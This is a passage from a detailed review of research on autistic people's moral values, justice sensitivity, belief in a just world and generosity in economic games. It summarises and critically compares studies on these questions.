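The online "autistic" group included people waiting for a diagnosis and people who considered themselves autistic without one. Some of them might not meet the diagnostic criteria, which could have made the difference look smaller than it is. But people who feel out of place in groups may be more likely to consider themselves autistic, which would exaggerate the difference.

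Loustau and colleagues also describe an earlier interview study, in which Dempsey and colleagues asked autistic adults about moral transgressions. They mentioned care and fairness more often than binding values. The study had no non-autistic comparison group, and most of the participants were politically left-wing, so their politics might explain the result.

### Passwords, cookies and soup with a fork

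Autistic and non-autistic children differ less in binding values. In *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, 25 autistic and 23 non-autistic children aged 8 to 12 heard 24 short illustrated stories. There were four stories for each of five moral foundations, and four about harmless breaches of convention, such as eating soup with a fork. In a fairness story, a child took all the cookies. In a loyalty story, a child told a club's secret password to people outside the club. The children scored each act from 0 (not bad) to 5 (very bad), so each set of four stories had a maximum score of 20.

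The two groups did not differ reliably on any foundation. For care, the autistic children averaged 16.9 and the non-autistic children 17.1. A study this small can detect only medium or large differences, and the largest gap, on fairness (13.2 against 10.4, $p = 0.07$), may well be real. The clearest difference was on harmless breaches of convention, which the autistic children rated at 8.5 and the non-autistic children at 4.3. When autistic children thought such an act was bad, they recommended punishment 77% of the time; non-autistic children did so 32% of the time.

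The autistic children still distinguished manners from morals, and thought that eating soup with a fork was much less bad than punching someone. In interviews with six children from each group, the autistic children more often excused an act because it hadn't harmed anybody. The researchers suggest that autistic children may often get into trouble for breaking conventions, and so assume that other children should too. The autistic group also had a lower average IQ (90 against 104), and the comparison of ratings for these stories did not account for this difference.

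The table sets out how autistic participants scored relative to non-autistic participants. A dash means that the study found no reliable difference.

| Sample | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and colleagues, women | – | higher | lower | lower | – |
| Greenberg and colleagues, men | – | – | – | – | – |
| Loustau and colleagues, Boston | – | – | – | lower | lower |
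| Loustau and colleagues, online | – | higher | lower | lower | lower |
| *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* | – | – | – | – | – |

The result for care matters most for value robustness, and the evidence for it goes beyond small studies that found no difference. In the online study, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 points lower in autistic people to 0.24 points higher, on a six-point scale. This rules out more than a trivial reduction in how much autistic people of this kind say they care about harm. Fairness scores were higher among autistic participants in all five samples, though reliably so in only two, so a small average difference seems likely. The results also make it less likely that autistic people care more about purity, a possibility raised by the experiment with tomato soup.

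### Why might autistic people value groups less?

Loustau and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower binding scores. Autistic people may pay less attention to who belongs to which group, and there is some evidence that they hold fewer stereotypes. Or they may dislike ambiguity. A punch has an obvious victim, but it is harder to say who suffers when someone criticises their own country abroad, and whether that counts as disloyal depends on the situation.

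Greenberg and colleagues predicted the difference for another reason, which is that autistic people are more socially isolated, by choice or because others exclude them. Only isolation by choice would point to reduced social reward. A person whose classmates excluded them may have had an ordinary wish to belong but learned that groups don't deserve much loyalty. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* mentions earlier research in which some autistic adults described feeling more loyalty and empathy towards other autistic adults and animals than towards non-autistic peers. This suggests that some autistic people have plenty of loyalty but direct it elsewhere.

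Autistic participants scored lower on binding values and about the same on care, which is what we'd expect if social reward shapes some values and not others. But social exclusion could also explain this pattern, and none of these studies measured how rewarding the participants found company. The difference in binding values is also too small and inconsistent to justify describing autistic people as individualists.

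### Four perspectives on injustice

Justice sensitivity is a personality trait that describes how readily someone notices injustice and how strongly they react to it. It differs from valuing fairness, because a person can rate fairness as extremely important and still not be very upset when someone jumps a queue. Psychologists measure justice sensitivity from four perspectives. Suppose a manager shares out holiday shifts unfairly. A worker who gets too many is the victim, a colleague who watches this happen is an observer, a worker who gets Christmas off at the victim's expense is a beneficiary, and the manager is the perpetrator. Someone may react strongly from one of these positions and hardly at all from another.

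Researchers usually measure sensitivity to injustice with the Justice Sensitivity Inventory. *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* describes a scale with ten statements for each perspective, such as victim or observer, which people rate from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("exactly"). *Interrelations of Justice, Rejection, Provocation, and Moral Disgust Sensitivity* used a version with five statements per perspective. Its victim scale includes "I cannot easily bear it when others take advantage of me", and the observer scale has a matching statement about someone who takes advantage of others. The shortest version, used in *…And justice for all*, takes only a minute or two, but its two statements per perspective give a rough measurement.

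Researchers often combine the observer, beneficiary and perpetrator scores into one measure of sensitivity on behalf of others. People who score high on it tend to be agreeable, conscientious and empathetic, while those with high victim scores tend to be more neurotic and less agreeable. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* reports results from bargaining games that also suggest observer and beneficiary scores reflect concern about injustice to other people. The claim that autistic people are "more sensitive to injustice" could therefore mean that they are more troubled by what happens to others or quicker to resent what happens to themselves. Only the first would be good evidence that they care about others despite reduced social reward.

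Nobody appears to have published a study that gave autistic people any of these scales. Simply Psychology's *Justice Sensitivity in Autism*, a review of the research, found none as of late 2026. Much of the writing on autistic justice sensitivity therefore relies on personal accounts and studies of related subjects.

### What autistic people say and do about unfairness

In *I fit the category of the box, it just doesn’t describe me*, a study of autism questionnaires, autistic women and gender-diverse people said the questionnaires should ask about justice and fairness. One called it "such a fundamental part of being autistic". Participants described refusing to compromise over injustice even when they lost other people's approval as a result. They also said that empathy varies widely among autistic people, from unusually strong to unusually weak.

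Browne and colleagues (2026), whose work Simply Psychology summarises, interviewed 20 autistic adults in Australia about their mental health. Some described a passion for social justice that often grew out of injustice or bullying they had experienced. They also said seeing an injustice without acting on it disturbed their peace of mind. One participant said autistic people "have to stand up, because otherwise we become victims."

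These accounts are good evidence that a strong sense of justice matters to some autistic people and that they connect it with being autistic. But neither study compared them with non-autistic people, many of whom would also say that they can't stand unfairness, so the accounts can't show that autistic people have a stronger sense of justice than others. People who volunteer for such research may also be more involved in advocacy than most autistic people.

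A study of school bullying provides some evidence about behaviour. According to Simply Psychology, Schrooten and colleagues compared the roles that 260 autistic and 743 non-autistic Dutch adolescents took when bullying occurred. Autistic boys were more likely than non-autistic boys to defend the victim, but also more likely to stay out of it. Autistic girls were more likely than non-autistic girls to be victims. The two groups attended different kinds of school, and a boy in a small special school may have more opportunity to step in, or less to fear from the bully.

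Defending a classmate carries a risk, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a questionnaire answer. But if one risk is losing popularity, a boy who cares less about popularity has less to lose, so he might defend the victim more often than classmates who are just as concerned.

Experiments with younger children give conflicting impressions. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* reports that autistic children aged 6 to 12 were more likely than non-autistic children to say that a child who hits another should be punished. In another study of the same age group, non-autistic children cooperated less with a partner who had behaved immorally, while autistic children cooperated as much as before. The autistic children may have cared less about the partner's behaviour, or thought it irrelevant to the game. In games with money, autistic children have often accepted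 unfair offers that other children refuse. *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* reports that autistic adults were more generous than non-autistic adults to people they barely know.

Very little is known about how autistic employees respond to injustice at work. Simply Psychology describes autistic employees who feel compelled to challenge unfair practices even when it puts them at odds with their supervisors, but it found no study that measured how autistic employees react to unfair procedures. An employee might also speak up without reacting more strongly to the injustice, because they don't notice the hint to stay quiet.

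Loustau and colleagues' work on envy gives a reason to expect autistic people to score lower on sensitivity to injustice as a victim. Participants imagined being a person with certain goals and then read about two acquaintances. One had the same goals and was much more successful, while the other had different goals and was about as successful as the participant. The researchers measured how much more envy, or pleasure at misfortune, participants felt towards the successful rival than towards the other acquaintance. Autistic participants reported less pleasure at the rival's misfortunes in the Boston sample and less envy in the online sample. The samples differ in which emotion was weaker, but both results suggest that autistic people compare themselves with others less. Someone who seldom makes such comparisons will less often notice that a colleague has a better deal, and might well disagree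 with one of the victim statements on the short scale, "It annoys me when others are undeservedly better off than me".

### Do people get what they deserve?

The largest difference in this area is in how fair people think the world is. In *Less Illusion of a Just World in People with Formally Diagnosed Autism*, Bertrams (2020) surveyed 588 people in the United States, 60 of whom said they had an autism diagnosis. All participants rated seven statements, such as "I feel that most people get what they are entitled to have", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Autistic participants had lower total scores ($d = 0.73$), so there is about a 70% chance that a random non-autistic participant believes in a just world more than a random autistic one.

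On average, autistic participants mildly disagreed that people get what they deserve, scoring about 2.9 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Non-autistic participants were close to neutral, at about 3.9.

Bertrams tested three possible reasons for the gap. Autistic participants felt that life had treated them less fairly, thought they had less control over what happened to them, and were less prone to flattering self-deception. In separate analyses, perceived unfair treatment accounted for 3.8 points of the roughly 7-point gap in total scores, perceived lack of control for 2.8, and lower self-deception for 1.6. These add up to more than the gap, so the explanations must overlap. Bertrams measured everything at the same time, so the causes could also run the other way. Someone who already thinks the world is unjust may be quicker to conclude that it has treated them unjustly.

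Bertrams emphasises clear-sightedness and describes the result partly as an autistic strength. Personal experience may matter at least as much, because people who have trouble finding work have fairly good reason to doubt that effort is rewarded. In this sample, 37% of the autistic participants were unemployed, compared with 12% of the others, and the analysis did not adjust for employment.

Doubting that the world is just is a judgment about facts, and it doesn't determine how someone feels about injustice. A person who thinks life is unfair may campaign against it or not care. But the doubt probably affects how people judge victims. People who believe strongly in a just world often blame victims, because innocent victims threaten that belief. Bertrams suggests that autistic people may sometimes judge victims more fairly because they hold the belief less strongly, but the study didn't test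 this.

*Autismus/autistische Eigenschaften und der Glaube an eine gerechte Welt* (Bertrams, 2021), a follow-up study of 490 people without an autism diagnosis, complicates the explanation. People with more autistic traits believed less in a just world in the United States, but not reliably so in Britain. This belief is generally stronger in the United States. Bertrams proposes that autistic people absorb less of their culture's values, so they differ most from others where the culture promotes a belief most strongly.

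This conflicts with Brewer and colleagues' suggestion that autistic people rely on learned social norms to judge what is acceptable to say. If autistic people do absorb less from their culture, a shared culture is a weaker explanation for why they care about harm as much as others do, and value robustness is a better one. But the evidence is thin, because the difference between the two countries was only just significant ($p = 0.04$), and autistic traits in people without a diagnosis may not work the same way as autism.

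### Principles, bullying, rules or ADHD?

If autistic people do react more strongly to injustice, there are at least four plausible reasons. One is that they hold firmer principles. Their higher fairness scores fit this, as does a small experiment in which autistic young people were more likely to turn down money that supported a bad cause. But the difference in scores is small, and people who value fairness more don't necessarily have a stronger emotional reaction when someone is unfair.

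Personal experience of mistreatment is probably the best-supported explanation. Trundle and colleagues (2023) pooled 34 studies of autistic people and, as Simply Psychology reports, estimated that 44% had been victimised. Bertrams's autistic participants felt unfairly treated, and several of the Australian interviewees traced their sense of justice to their own treatment. But nobody has shown that victimisation raises justice sensitivity in autistic people. Justice sensitivity could instead lead to victimisation, since a child who protests about every broken rule may attract bullies. And if victimisation were the whole explanation, the 56% who hadn't experienced it should have ordinary justice sensitivity scores.

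Mistreatment could also act through depression. *Long-Term Associations of Justice Sensitivity, Rejection Sensitivity, and Depressive Symptoms* (Bondü, Sahyazici-Knaak and Esser, 2017) followed 1,665 people aged 9 to 21. Those with more depressive symptoms at the start had higher victim sensitivity later. High victim sensitivity also made depressive symptoms more persistent. A depressed autistic teenager might therefore score high on victim sensitivity without caring more about justice than other depressed teenagers do.

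Insistence on rules would explain why autistic children were so strict about soup and pyjamas. It is also compatible with autistic adults' lower scores for authority, because someone can want rules to apply equally to everybody without thinking that the boss deserves deference. Following a rule is often also the fair thing to do, as in a queue, but when the rule itself is unfair, it is unclear whether a rule-minded person would choose the rule or fairness.

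ADHD is the remaining possibility, and the only one researchers have tested with the right questionnaires. Simply Psychology reports that Bondü and Esser (2015) surveyed 1,235 young people and found stronger reactions to injustice in those with ADHD traits. Stimpunks (2022), a community website, quotes a study in which participants with ADHD scored higher on sensitivity to injustice as observers and as beneficiaries. If that result is right, people with ADHD don't react only to injustice against themselves.

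Eight of the 25 autistic children in the moral foundations study also had ADHD, so ADHD could easily explain some of an autistic group's justice sensitivity, but probably not much. If ADHD raised justice sensitivity scores by half a standard deviation and autism had no effect, a group in which 32% of people have ADHD would average only 0.16 standard deviations above a group in which nobody does. A large difference between autistic and non-autistic people would need some other explanation as well.

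### A study that could separate them

The four explanations make different predictions about who should react strongly, and to what.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Firmer principles | Strong reactions to unfairness from all four perspectives, even when no rule forbids it |
| Victimisation | Higher scores mainly in people who have experienced mistreatment, autistic or not |
| Insistence on rules | Strong reactions to any broken rule, including harmless breaches and breaches of unfair rules |
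| ADHD | Higher scores only in people with ADHD, autistic or not |

A useful study would recruit people with autism only, ADHD only, both and neither, and give everyone the full 40-statement inventory. Loustau and colleagues calculated that they needed 202 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d = 0.28$. Four groups of that size would total about 800 people, which is realistic for an online study if the researchers can verify the diagnoses.

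The researchers would first need to check that autistic people understand the statements the way others do. "Taking advantage of someone" involves intentions, and a person may miss it but feel strongly about it once someone points it out. The study should therefore include scenarios that state the facts plainly, and ask separately how often people notice someone being taken advantage of and how much they mind.

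Some of the scenarios should set fairness against rules. In one, a teacher breaks the rule that everyone gets an hour for a test by giving extra time to a pupil with a broken wrist. In another, a school follows a rule that only children whose parents donated money may use the new football pitch. People who care mainly about rules should object to the extra time, and those who care mainly about fairness should object to the restriction on the pitch.

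Victimisation is harder to study because researchers can't assign people to be bullied, and adults who are sensitive to injustice may remember more bullying. The best study would measure justice sensitivity in children of about eight and follow them through secondary school, collecting reports of bullying from the children, their teachers and their classmates. If autistic children already reacted more strongly before any bullying, bullying couldn't be the only cause. If the difference appeared only among those who were later bullied, bullying would probably be the main cause. The study should also measure depression, to show whether it raises victim scores in particular.

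The study would test whether values are robust only if it also measured how rewarding each participant finds company. If scores from the observer's and beneficiary's perspectives were lowest in the people who find company least rewarding, concern about injustice to others would seem to depend on social reward. If those scores were unrelated to social reward in a large enough sample, with a wide enough range of social reward, that would be much better evidence of robustness than autistic people's average score on any questionnaire so far.

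## Are autistic people fair and generous with money?

Experiments conflict on how generous autistic people are with money. In Britain, Germany and Japan, autistic and non-autistic adults were about equally generous to their nearest and dearest, but the autistic adults were more generous to near-strangers. In two American studies, autistic participants gave less. Autistic children tend to offer as much as other children, but they accept unfair offers more often.

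### Two ways to divide £10

Most of the research on children uses two games from economics. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. If Ann has £10 and offers Ben £2, for example, refusing would cost Ben £2 and Ann £8.

*A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* (Robson, Repetto and colleagues, 2019) reports that people typically offer 30% to 50% in the ultimatum game and tend to refuse offers below about 30%. In the dictator game, people give around 20%. A player who cared only about money would make the smallest possible offer in the ultimatum game, accept anything above zero, and give nothing as a dictator.

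The dictator game measures generosity more cleanly than the ultimatum game, where a large offer may only be a way to avoid a refusal. Refusing a low offer shows that a player minds unfairness enough to give up money to punish it. Accepting one is harder to interpret, because Ben may not mind the unfairness, or he may mind it and still want the £2.

### Children and unfair offers

In *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Share Fairly and Reciprocally?* (Hartley and Fisher, 2018), 15 autistic and 18 non-autistic children played both games with a hand puppet. The child and the puppet took turns dividing eight stickers. The puppet offered four stickers on one turn and one on another.

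The two groups of children made almost identical offers. Autistic children offered 40% of the stickers in the ultimatum game and 35% in the dictator game, while non-autistic children offered 42% and 34%. Both groups cited fairness about equally often when explaining their choices. They differed in how they reacted to the puppet. Six of the 15 autistic children accepted a single sticker, compared with two of the 18 non-autistic children ($p = 0.054$). Autistic children also reciprocated less in the ultimatum game, answering a fair offer with a fair one or an unfair offer with an unfair one 49% of the time, compared with 78.5% for non-autistic children.

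Hartley and Fisher worry that children who don't reciprocate will find it harder to make friends. That seems right when children don't return fair offers, and autistic children returned 56% of them, compared with 93% for non-autistic children. But the reciprocity score also falls when a child doesn't retaliate against an unfair offer. After a third of unfair offers, autistic children gave the puppet more than half of the stickers, which non-autistic children never did.

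The autistic children were nine years old on average and the non-autistic children were four, which seriously weakens the comparison. Hartley and Fisher matched the groups on vocabulary so that both could follow the rules. But children's ideas about fairness change a lot between four and nine, so the differences between the groups could come from age rather than autism. Age could also hide a difference where the groups made equal offers, because non-autistic nine-year-olds might have offered more than the autistic children did.

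*The fair decision-making of children and adolescents with high-functioning autism spectrum disorder* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by comparing 31 autistic and 38 non-autistic participants of similar ages, from 6 to 16. Participants only accepted or rejected offers, presented by a computer, to split 10, 20 or 30 yuan. Both groups accepted most even splits. When the offer was only 20% of the money, autistic participants accepted it 46.8% of the time and non-autistic participants 22.2%, a difference of about $d = 0.7$. Age therefore probably doesn't explain all of the difference in the sticker game. Ability might explain some of it, since the autistic participants' average IQ was 106 and the others' was 118.

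The gap may close as children grow up. Autistic children aged 11 or under accepted 53% of the unfair offers, while autistic adolescents accepted 22% and did not differ reliably from non-autistic adolescents. Judging from the averages, there were only six autistic adolescents, so this is weak evidence on its own. But Jin and colleagues also cite a study of 11- to 17-year-olds that found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to offers.

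Hartley and Fisher describe three earlier experiments. Sally and Hill gave autistic and non-autistic children aged 6 to 15 computer versions of the dictator and ultimatum games. Autistic children offered as much as the others in the dictator game, but in the ultimatum game many of them offered nothing or one point out of ten, especially those who failed a false-belief test. If they had been selfish, they should have given less in the dictator game too. More likely, they didn't foresee that the other player would refuse such low offers.

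In a game by Schmitz and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic children chose between one coin each and an unequal split that gave two coins to one player and one to the other. Most children in both groups preferred the equal split, but autistic children more often chose an unequal one, including the one that favoured the other player. Paulus and Rosal-Grifoll found that autistic children aged 3 to 6 gave away most of what they had, while non-autistic children divided it equally. None of these experiments suggests that autistic children are greedier than other children, though several suggest that they mind inequality less, whether they gain or lose by it.

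### The price of a friend and the price of a stranger

The research on adults mostly concerns social discounting, which is the fall in what people will give up for others as those others become less close to them. Participants imagine the people in their lives in order of closeness, from the dearest at 1 to a stranger at 100. Researchers then find out how much money each participant would give up so that the person at a particular distance receives some. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* gives the usual formula:

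$$v = \frac{V_0}{1 + kN}$$

Here $v$ is the amount a participant will give up for someone at social distance $N$, $V_0$ is the amount before any discount for distance, and $k$ sets how quickly generosity falls with distance. The table shows two invented people who both have a $V_0$ of $60. Their values of $k$ are also invented.

| Social distance $N$ | Gives up if $k = 0.01$ | Gives up if $k = 0.05$ |
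|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest person) | $59 | $57 |
| 20 | $50 | $30 |
| 50 | $40 | $17 |
| 100 (stranger) | $30 | $10 |

These two people treat their closest friends almost identically, but one would give up three times as much as the other for a stranger.

Researchers can estimate $k$ from a series of simple choices. In *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, one choice is between $40 for yourself and $55 for the person at distance 25. Someone who finds these equally attractive has a $k$ of 0.015, because $55 / (1 + 0.015 \times 25) = 40$. Someone who prefers the $40 has a higher $k$. $k$ tends to be low in people who have made extraordinary sacrifices for others, and high in people with strong psychopathic traits, as Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025) found in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*.

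### Generosity as an angle

The most careful of the studies that found autistic adults more generous is *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*. It used a questionnaire in which people divide money between themselves and someone else by picking one of nine points on a slider. There are six sliders, each with a different set of options. Researchers average what the participant allocated to themselves ($S$) and to the other person ($O$), and convert the two averages into an angle:

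$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{O - 50}{S - 50}\right)$$

In the published example, a fictional participant allocates an average of 83 to themselves and 73 to the other person. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 33 and 23. The angle whose tangent is $23/33$, or about 0.70, is 34.9 degrees. A larger angle means more concern for the other person relative to oneself. By convention, people between about −12 and 22 degrees are "individualistic", those between 22 and 57 are "prosocial", and those above 57 are "altruistic".

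The researchers tested 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults in London, with similar average IQs. Each participant filled in the questionnaire six times, once for each of six social distances. For each of the four closest distances, they thought of a particular person who didn't live with them or share their bank account. Distance 50 was someone they had met but whose name they couldn't remember, and distance 100 was a complete stranger.

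| Social distance | Autistic (average angle) | Non-autistic (average angle) | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6° | 40.5° | −0.06 |
| 5 | 35.7° | 30.6° | 0.36 |
| 10 | 31.9° | 26.7° | 0.32 |
| 20 | 28.2° | 21.3° | 0.46 |
| 50 | 20.4° | 7.8° | 0.78 |
| 100 | 15.3° | 6.0° | 0.52 |

Both groups were about equally generous to the closest person, but the autistic participants' generosity fell more slowly with distance ($p = 0.032$). The gap was widest for the half-remembered acquaintance at distance 50, where there is about a 71% chance that a random autistic participant was more generous than a random non-autistic one. This was the only distance at which the difference remained significant after a strict correction for six comparisons.

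Autistic adults were less self-interested towards near-strangers (distance 50) than non-autistic adults, but on average they still put themselves well ahead. Their average angle of 20.4 degrees corresponds to allocating about 37p above the baseline of 50 to the other person for every £1 above it they allocate to themselves. The non-autistic average of 7.8 degrees corresponds to about 14p. Both averages are in the "individualistic" range.

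In earlier studies, the generous option was the same equal split every time, so someone who liked to repeat an answer would have looked generous. This study was designed to avoid that possible flaw. A participant who always chose the same point on the slider would have produced six different divisions. The researchers also counted how many different angles each person produced across the six distances. Autistic participants averaged 4.54 and non-autistic participants 4.68, and three people in each group gave the same angle throughout. Repetition therefore doesn't explain the result. The groups also gave similar answers to questions about what money meant to them, such as power or security.

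The choices involved real money, but the stakes were small. A computer picked 12 of all the participants' choices to pay out. With 75 people making 36 choices each, a participant had roughly a one in six chance of having any of their choices paid.

### Germany and Japan

*Autistic adults show enhanced generosity to socially distant others* (Forbes, Chaliani and colleagues, 2024) had reported much the same result from Germany, and three researchers worked on both studies. In the German study, 28 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults chose between an equal split, with €75 for themselves and €75 for another person, and a larger sum for themselves with nothing for the other person (Hedrih, 2024, *Autistic adults tend to be more generous towards strangers, study finds*). A participant who turned down €115 to take the equal split gave up €40.

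Autistic participants chose the equal split 88% of the time and non-autistic participants 75% of the time, according to Mad in America's *Autistic Adults Display Greater Generosity to Strangers*. Most of the gap came from choices about distant people. The money was imaginary, and the autistic participants all came from an outpatient clinic. 32% of the autistic participants held a degree, compared with 76% of the non-autistic participants, so the groups may have differed in more than autism.

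Participants also saw the same outcomes described in two ways. The other person either started with nothing and could gain €75, or already had €75 and could lose it. Non-autistic participants were noticeably more generous when being selfish meant taking money away from someone, while autistic participants were almost equally generous in both versions. Forbes and colleagues call this "enhanced rationality" because the wording and the closeness of the recipient affected autistic people's choices less.

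In Japan, Tei and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of task, with the same fixed equal split. *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* reports that autistic participants were also as generous as non-autistic participants to people close to them, and more generous to distant people. Tei and colleagues also tested visual perspective-taking by asking participants what a scene looks like from another position. Autistic participants whose own viewpoint interfered more with this task tended to be more generous. This fits poorly with the idea that generosity depends on being good at taking another person's perspective, although seeing what someone else sees is very different from understanding what they need.

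### Less for acquaintances and less for charity

*Social Discounting in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Warnell, Maniscalco and colleagues, 2017) presented early results that point in the opposite direction. The study compared 16 autistic and 44 non-autistic adolescents and adults, with an average age of 20. Participants named the person closest to them, someone else they knew well, someone they knew a little, and someone they would recognise but didn't know well. They then chose repeatedly between an imaginary $100 for one of these people and a smaller amount for themselves. The smaller amount changed after each choice, so six choices were enough to estimate how much $100 for that person was worth to the participant. For example, if a participant would take $60 for themselves but not $40, the estimate would be between $40 and $60.

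The two groups valued the closest person's $100 about equally. Autistic participants valued the second person's $100 significantly less than non-autistic participants did ($p = 0.002$). They also valued the barely known person's $100 less, but that difference was not quite significant ($p = 0.062$). When Warnell and colleagues compared the autistic participants with only the 16 non-autistic participants who matched them in age, sex and verbal IQ, the differences were in the same direction but not significant. The full paper, published in 2019, used a matched comparison group and also concluded that autistic participants valued other people's rewards less.

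The autistic participants also placed less value on money that they themselves would have to wait for, so impatience may explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the full paper, the people who discounted others' money most steeply were not reliably those who discounted delayed money most steeply.

Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced social preferences in autism*, studied donations to real charities. Sixteen autistic and sixteen non-autistic adults saw 50 charities one at a time and decided how much of $60 to give to each. Twenty-five helped people, nine dealt with mental health, ten helped animals and six protected the environment. At the end, the researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out, so participants could treat each decision as if it were the only one.

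On average, autistic participants gave $8.69 to the charities for people and non-autistic participants gave $21.82. Autistic participants gave something 37% of the time, compared with 65% for non-autistic participants. Autistic participants also gave less across all charities ($10.01 against $17.97), but that difference was not significant. After adjusting for how much each person gave overall, autistic participants still gave less to charities for people.

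Donating cost participants less than these figures suggest, because they kept only 20% of whatever they didn't donate. Giving $21.82 cost a participant $4.36, and giving $8.69 cost $1.74. Someone who gave the smaller amount therefore kept $2.62 more, while the charity received about $13 less. The autistic participants' choices look less greedy given how little they gained, but also less generous, because they could have helped the charity more at little cost to themselves.

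Autistic participants also varied their donations less among the charities for people, giving similarly small amounts to nearly all of them, while non-autistic participants gave a lot to some and little to others. Autistic participants said that the pictures and descriptions of these charities motivated them less to give. The two groups gave similar ratings for how much the charities would help others, so the autistic participants apparently understood the benefits but found the appeals less moving.

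The result depends heavily on what counts as a charity for people. Autistic participants gave most to the mental health charities, and they gave considerably more than non-autistic participants to some of these, particularly those connected with autism. When Lin and colleagues combined the mental health charities with the other charities for people, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. More than half of the autistic participants also gave to Canine Assistants, which the researchers counted as an animal charity, although they note that it also benefits people. The experiment doesn't show that autistic people don't want to help people, since their donations seem to have depended more on which people a charity helped.

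### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | Average age of autistic participants | Generous option | Result for autistic participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* | 34 | A better division for the other person, on a slider | More generous to distant people |
| Forbes and colleagues | about 30 | An equal split | More generous to distant people |
| Tei and colleagues | 29 | An equal split | More generous to distant people |
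| Warnell and colleagues | 20 | All for the other person, nothing for oneself | Less generous outside the closest relationship |
| Lin and colleagues | 31 | A donation of any size | Less generous to charities for people |

Age could explain why the participants in Warnell and colleagues' study were less generous, since they were about ten years younger than those in the other studies. Autistic people might share more as they get older, just as autistic adolescents may catch up with others in refusing unfair offers. But age can't explain the result of the charity experiment, whose participants were about as old as those in the German and Japanese studies.

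Chance is a more serious possibility. With 16 people in each group, a study has only about a 28% chance of detecting a true difference of $d = 0.5$. The observed difference must exceed roughly 0.72 to be significant, so a significant result probably exaggerates the true difference. Lin and colleagues also used one-tailed tests for their main comparisons. On an ordinary two-tailed test, the difference in the amount given to charities for people would still be significant ($p$ of about 0.04), but the difference in how often participants gave would not quite be ($p$ of about 0.06). The three studies that found more generosity had larger groups, but none was large, and a single moderately large study with the opposite result would change the balance of evidence.

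Differences in how close the recipients were don't explain the conflict between the studies. *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* describes the 2019 paper by Warnell's team as finding less generosity towards close people. That would make the results compatible if autistic people gave less to friends and more to strangers, but the early results show no difference for the closest person. The studies also conflict for similar recipients. Autistic participants in London were more generous to an acquaintance at distance 50, while those in the American study tended to be less generous to the fourth person on the list, whom participants would recognise but didn't know well.

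Whether the recipient is autistic may matter more. In Rush, Keating and colleagues (2025), *Autistic and non-autistic prosocial decision-making*, 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic people decided whether to exert physical effort to earn rewards for themselves or for others. Both groups chose to work more for themselves, and neither group's choices depended on whether the other person was autistic. But once they had agreed to work, autistic participants used more force for autistic people than for non-autistic people, a difference not seen in non-autistic participants. This resembles the larger donations to autism charities. Many autistic people have also had more bad experiences with non-autistic people than with other autistic people, and a typical "stranger" in an experiment is presumably non-autistic. If anything, this should have made the autistic adults in London and Germany less generous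 to strangers than they would be to autistic strangers.

The generous option also differed between the studies, and this seems the most promising explanation. Participants in Germany and Japan could split the money equally, whereas in Warnell and colleagues' task one person always got everything. There is no obvious fair share for a charity either. Someone who believes in equal shares can choose an equal split when one is available, but has to rely on other feelings about the recipient when it isn't. Autistic people could then be more generous in the first situation and less generous in the second without contradiction. The London sliders are an intermediate case because they allow more or less equal divisions but don't offer the same equal split each time.

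### Is it a rule about fairness?

The researchers in London and Germany similarly propose that autistic adults apply fairness norms more consistently than others do. This fits with autistic adults' slightly higher fairness scores on the moral foundations questionnaire and with other research on consistency. *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* lists studies in which autistic people's decisions depended less on the wording of the options, or on money they had already spent and couldn't recover.

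The London results are a problem for the strongest version of this explanation. A person who applied one rule of fairness to everyone would produce the same angle at every distance, and only three of the 37 autistic participants did. Autistic participants' average angle fell from 39.6 degrees for the closest person to 15.3 degrees for a stranger. Autistic adults favour their friends, and fairness at most limits how strongly they do so.

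The experiments with children are even harder to reconcile with the idea that autistic people care more than others about equal shares. If they did, autistic children shouldn't accept a fifth of the money so readily, or choose unequal splits more often. A desire to make the total as large as possible would better explain the children's choices. Accepting £2 out of £10 leaves the two players with £10 between them, and refusing leaves them with nothing. In Schmitz and colleagues' game, the unequal splits gave the players three coins in total, and the equal split gave them two.

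Wanting the largest total could also explain the German results, because €75 each comes to more than €115 for one person. But it doesn't explain the American results. Every choice in Warnell and colleagues' task offered the other person more than the participant, and each dollar given to charity cost only 20 cents, so people with this motive should have given generously in both. Autistic people may develop a stronger preference for equality as they grow up, but nobody has followed the same people for long enough to find out.

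*Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* suggests a way to separate the two motives. Its questionnaire has further items, which the London study didn't use, that ask people to choose between an equal split and a larger total. Suppose the options are £80 each, or £100 for you and £70 for me. The first is equal, but the second gives us £10 more in total. If autistic adults chose £80 each more often than other adults did, fairness would be the better explanation.

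Another possibility is that autistic people respond less to details about the other person, rather than following a rule. This could look like impartiality in one experiment and indifference in another. Their giving varied less with closeness to the recipient in London, with wording in Germany and with the particular charity in California. In *Vicarious effort-based decision-making in autism spectrum disorders*, Mosner, Kinard and colleagues (2017) found that when participants chose how hard to work for someone else's reward, autistic participants were less sensitive to its size than non-autistic participants. The groups showed no such difference when working for themselves.

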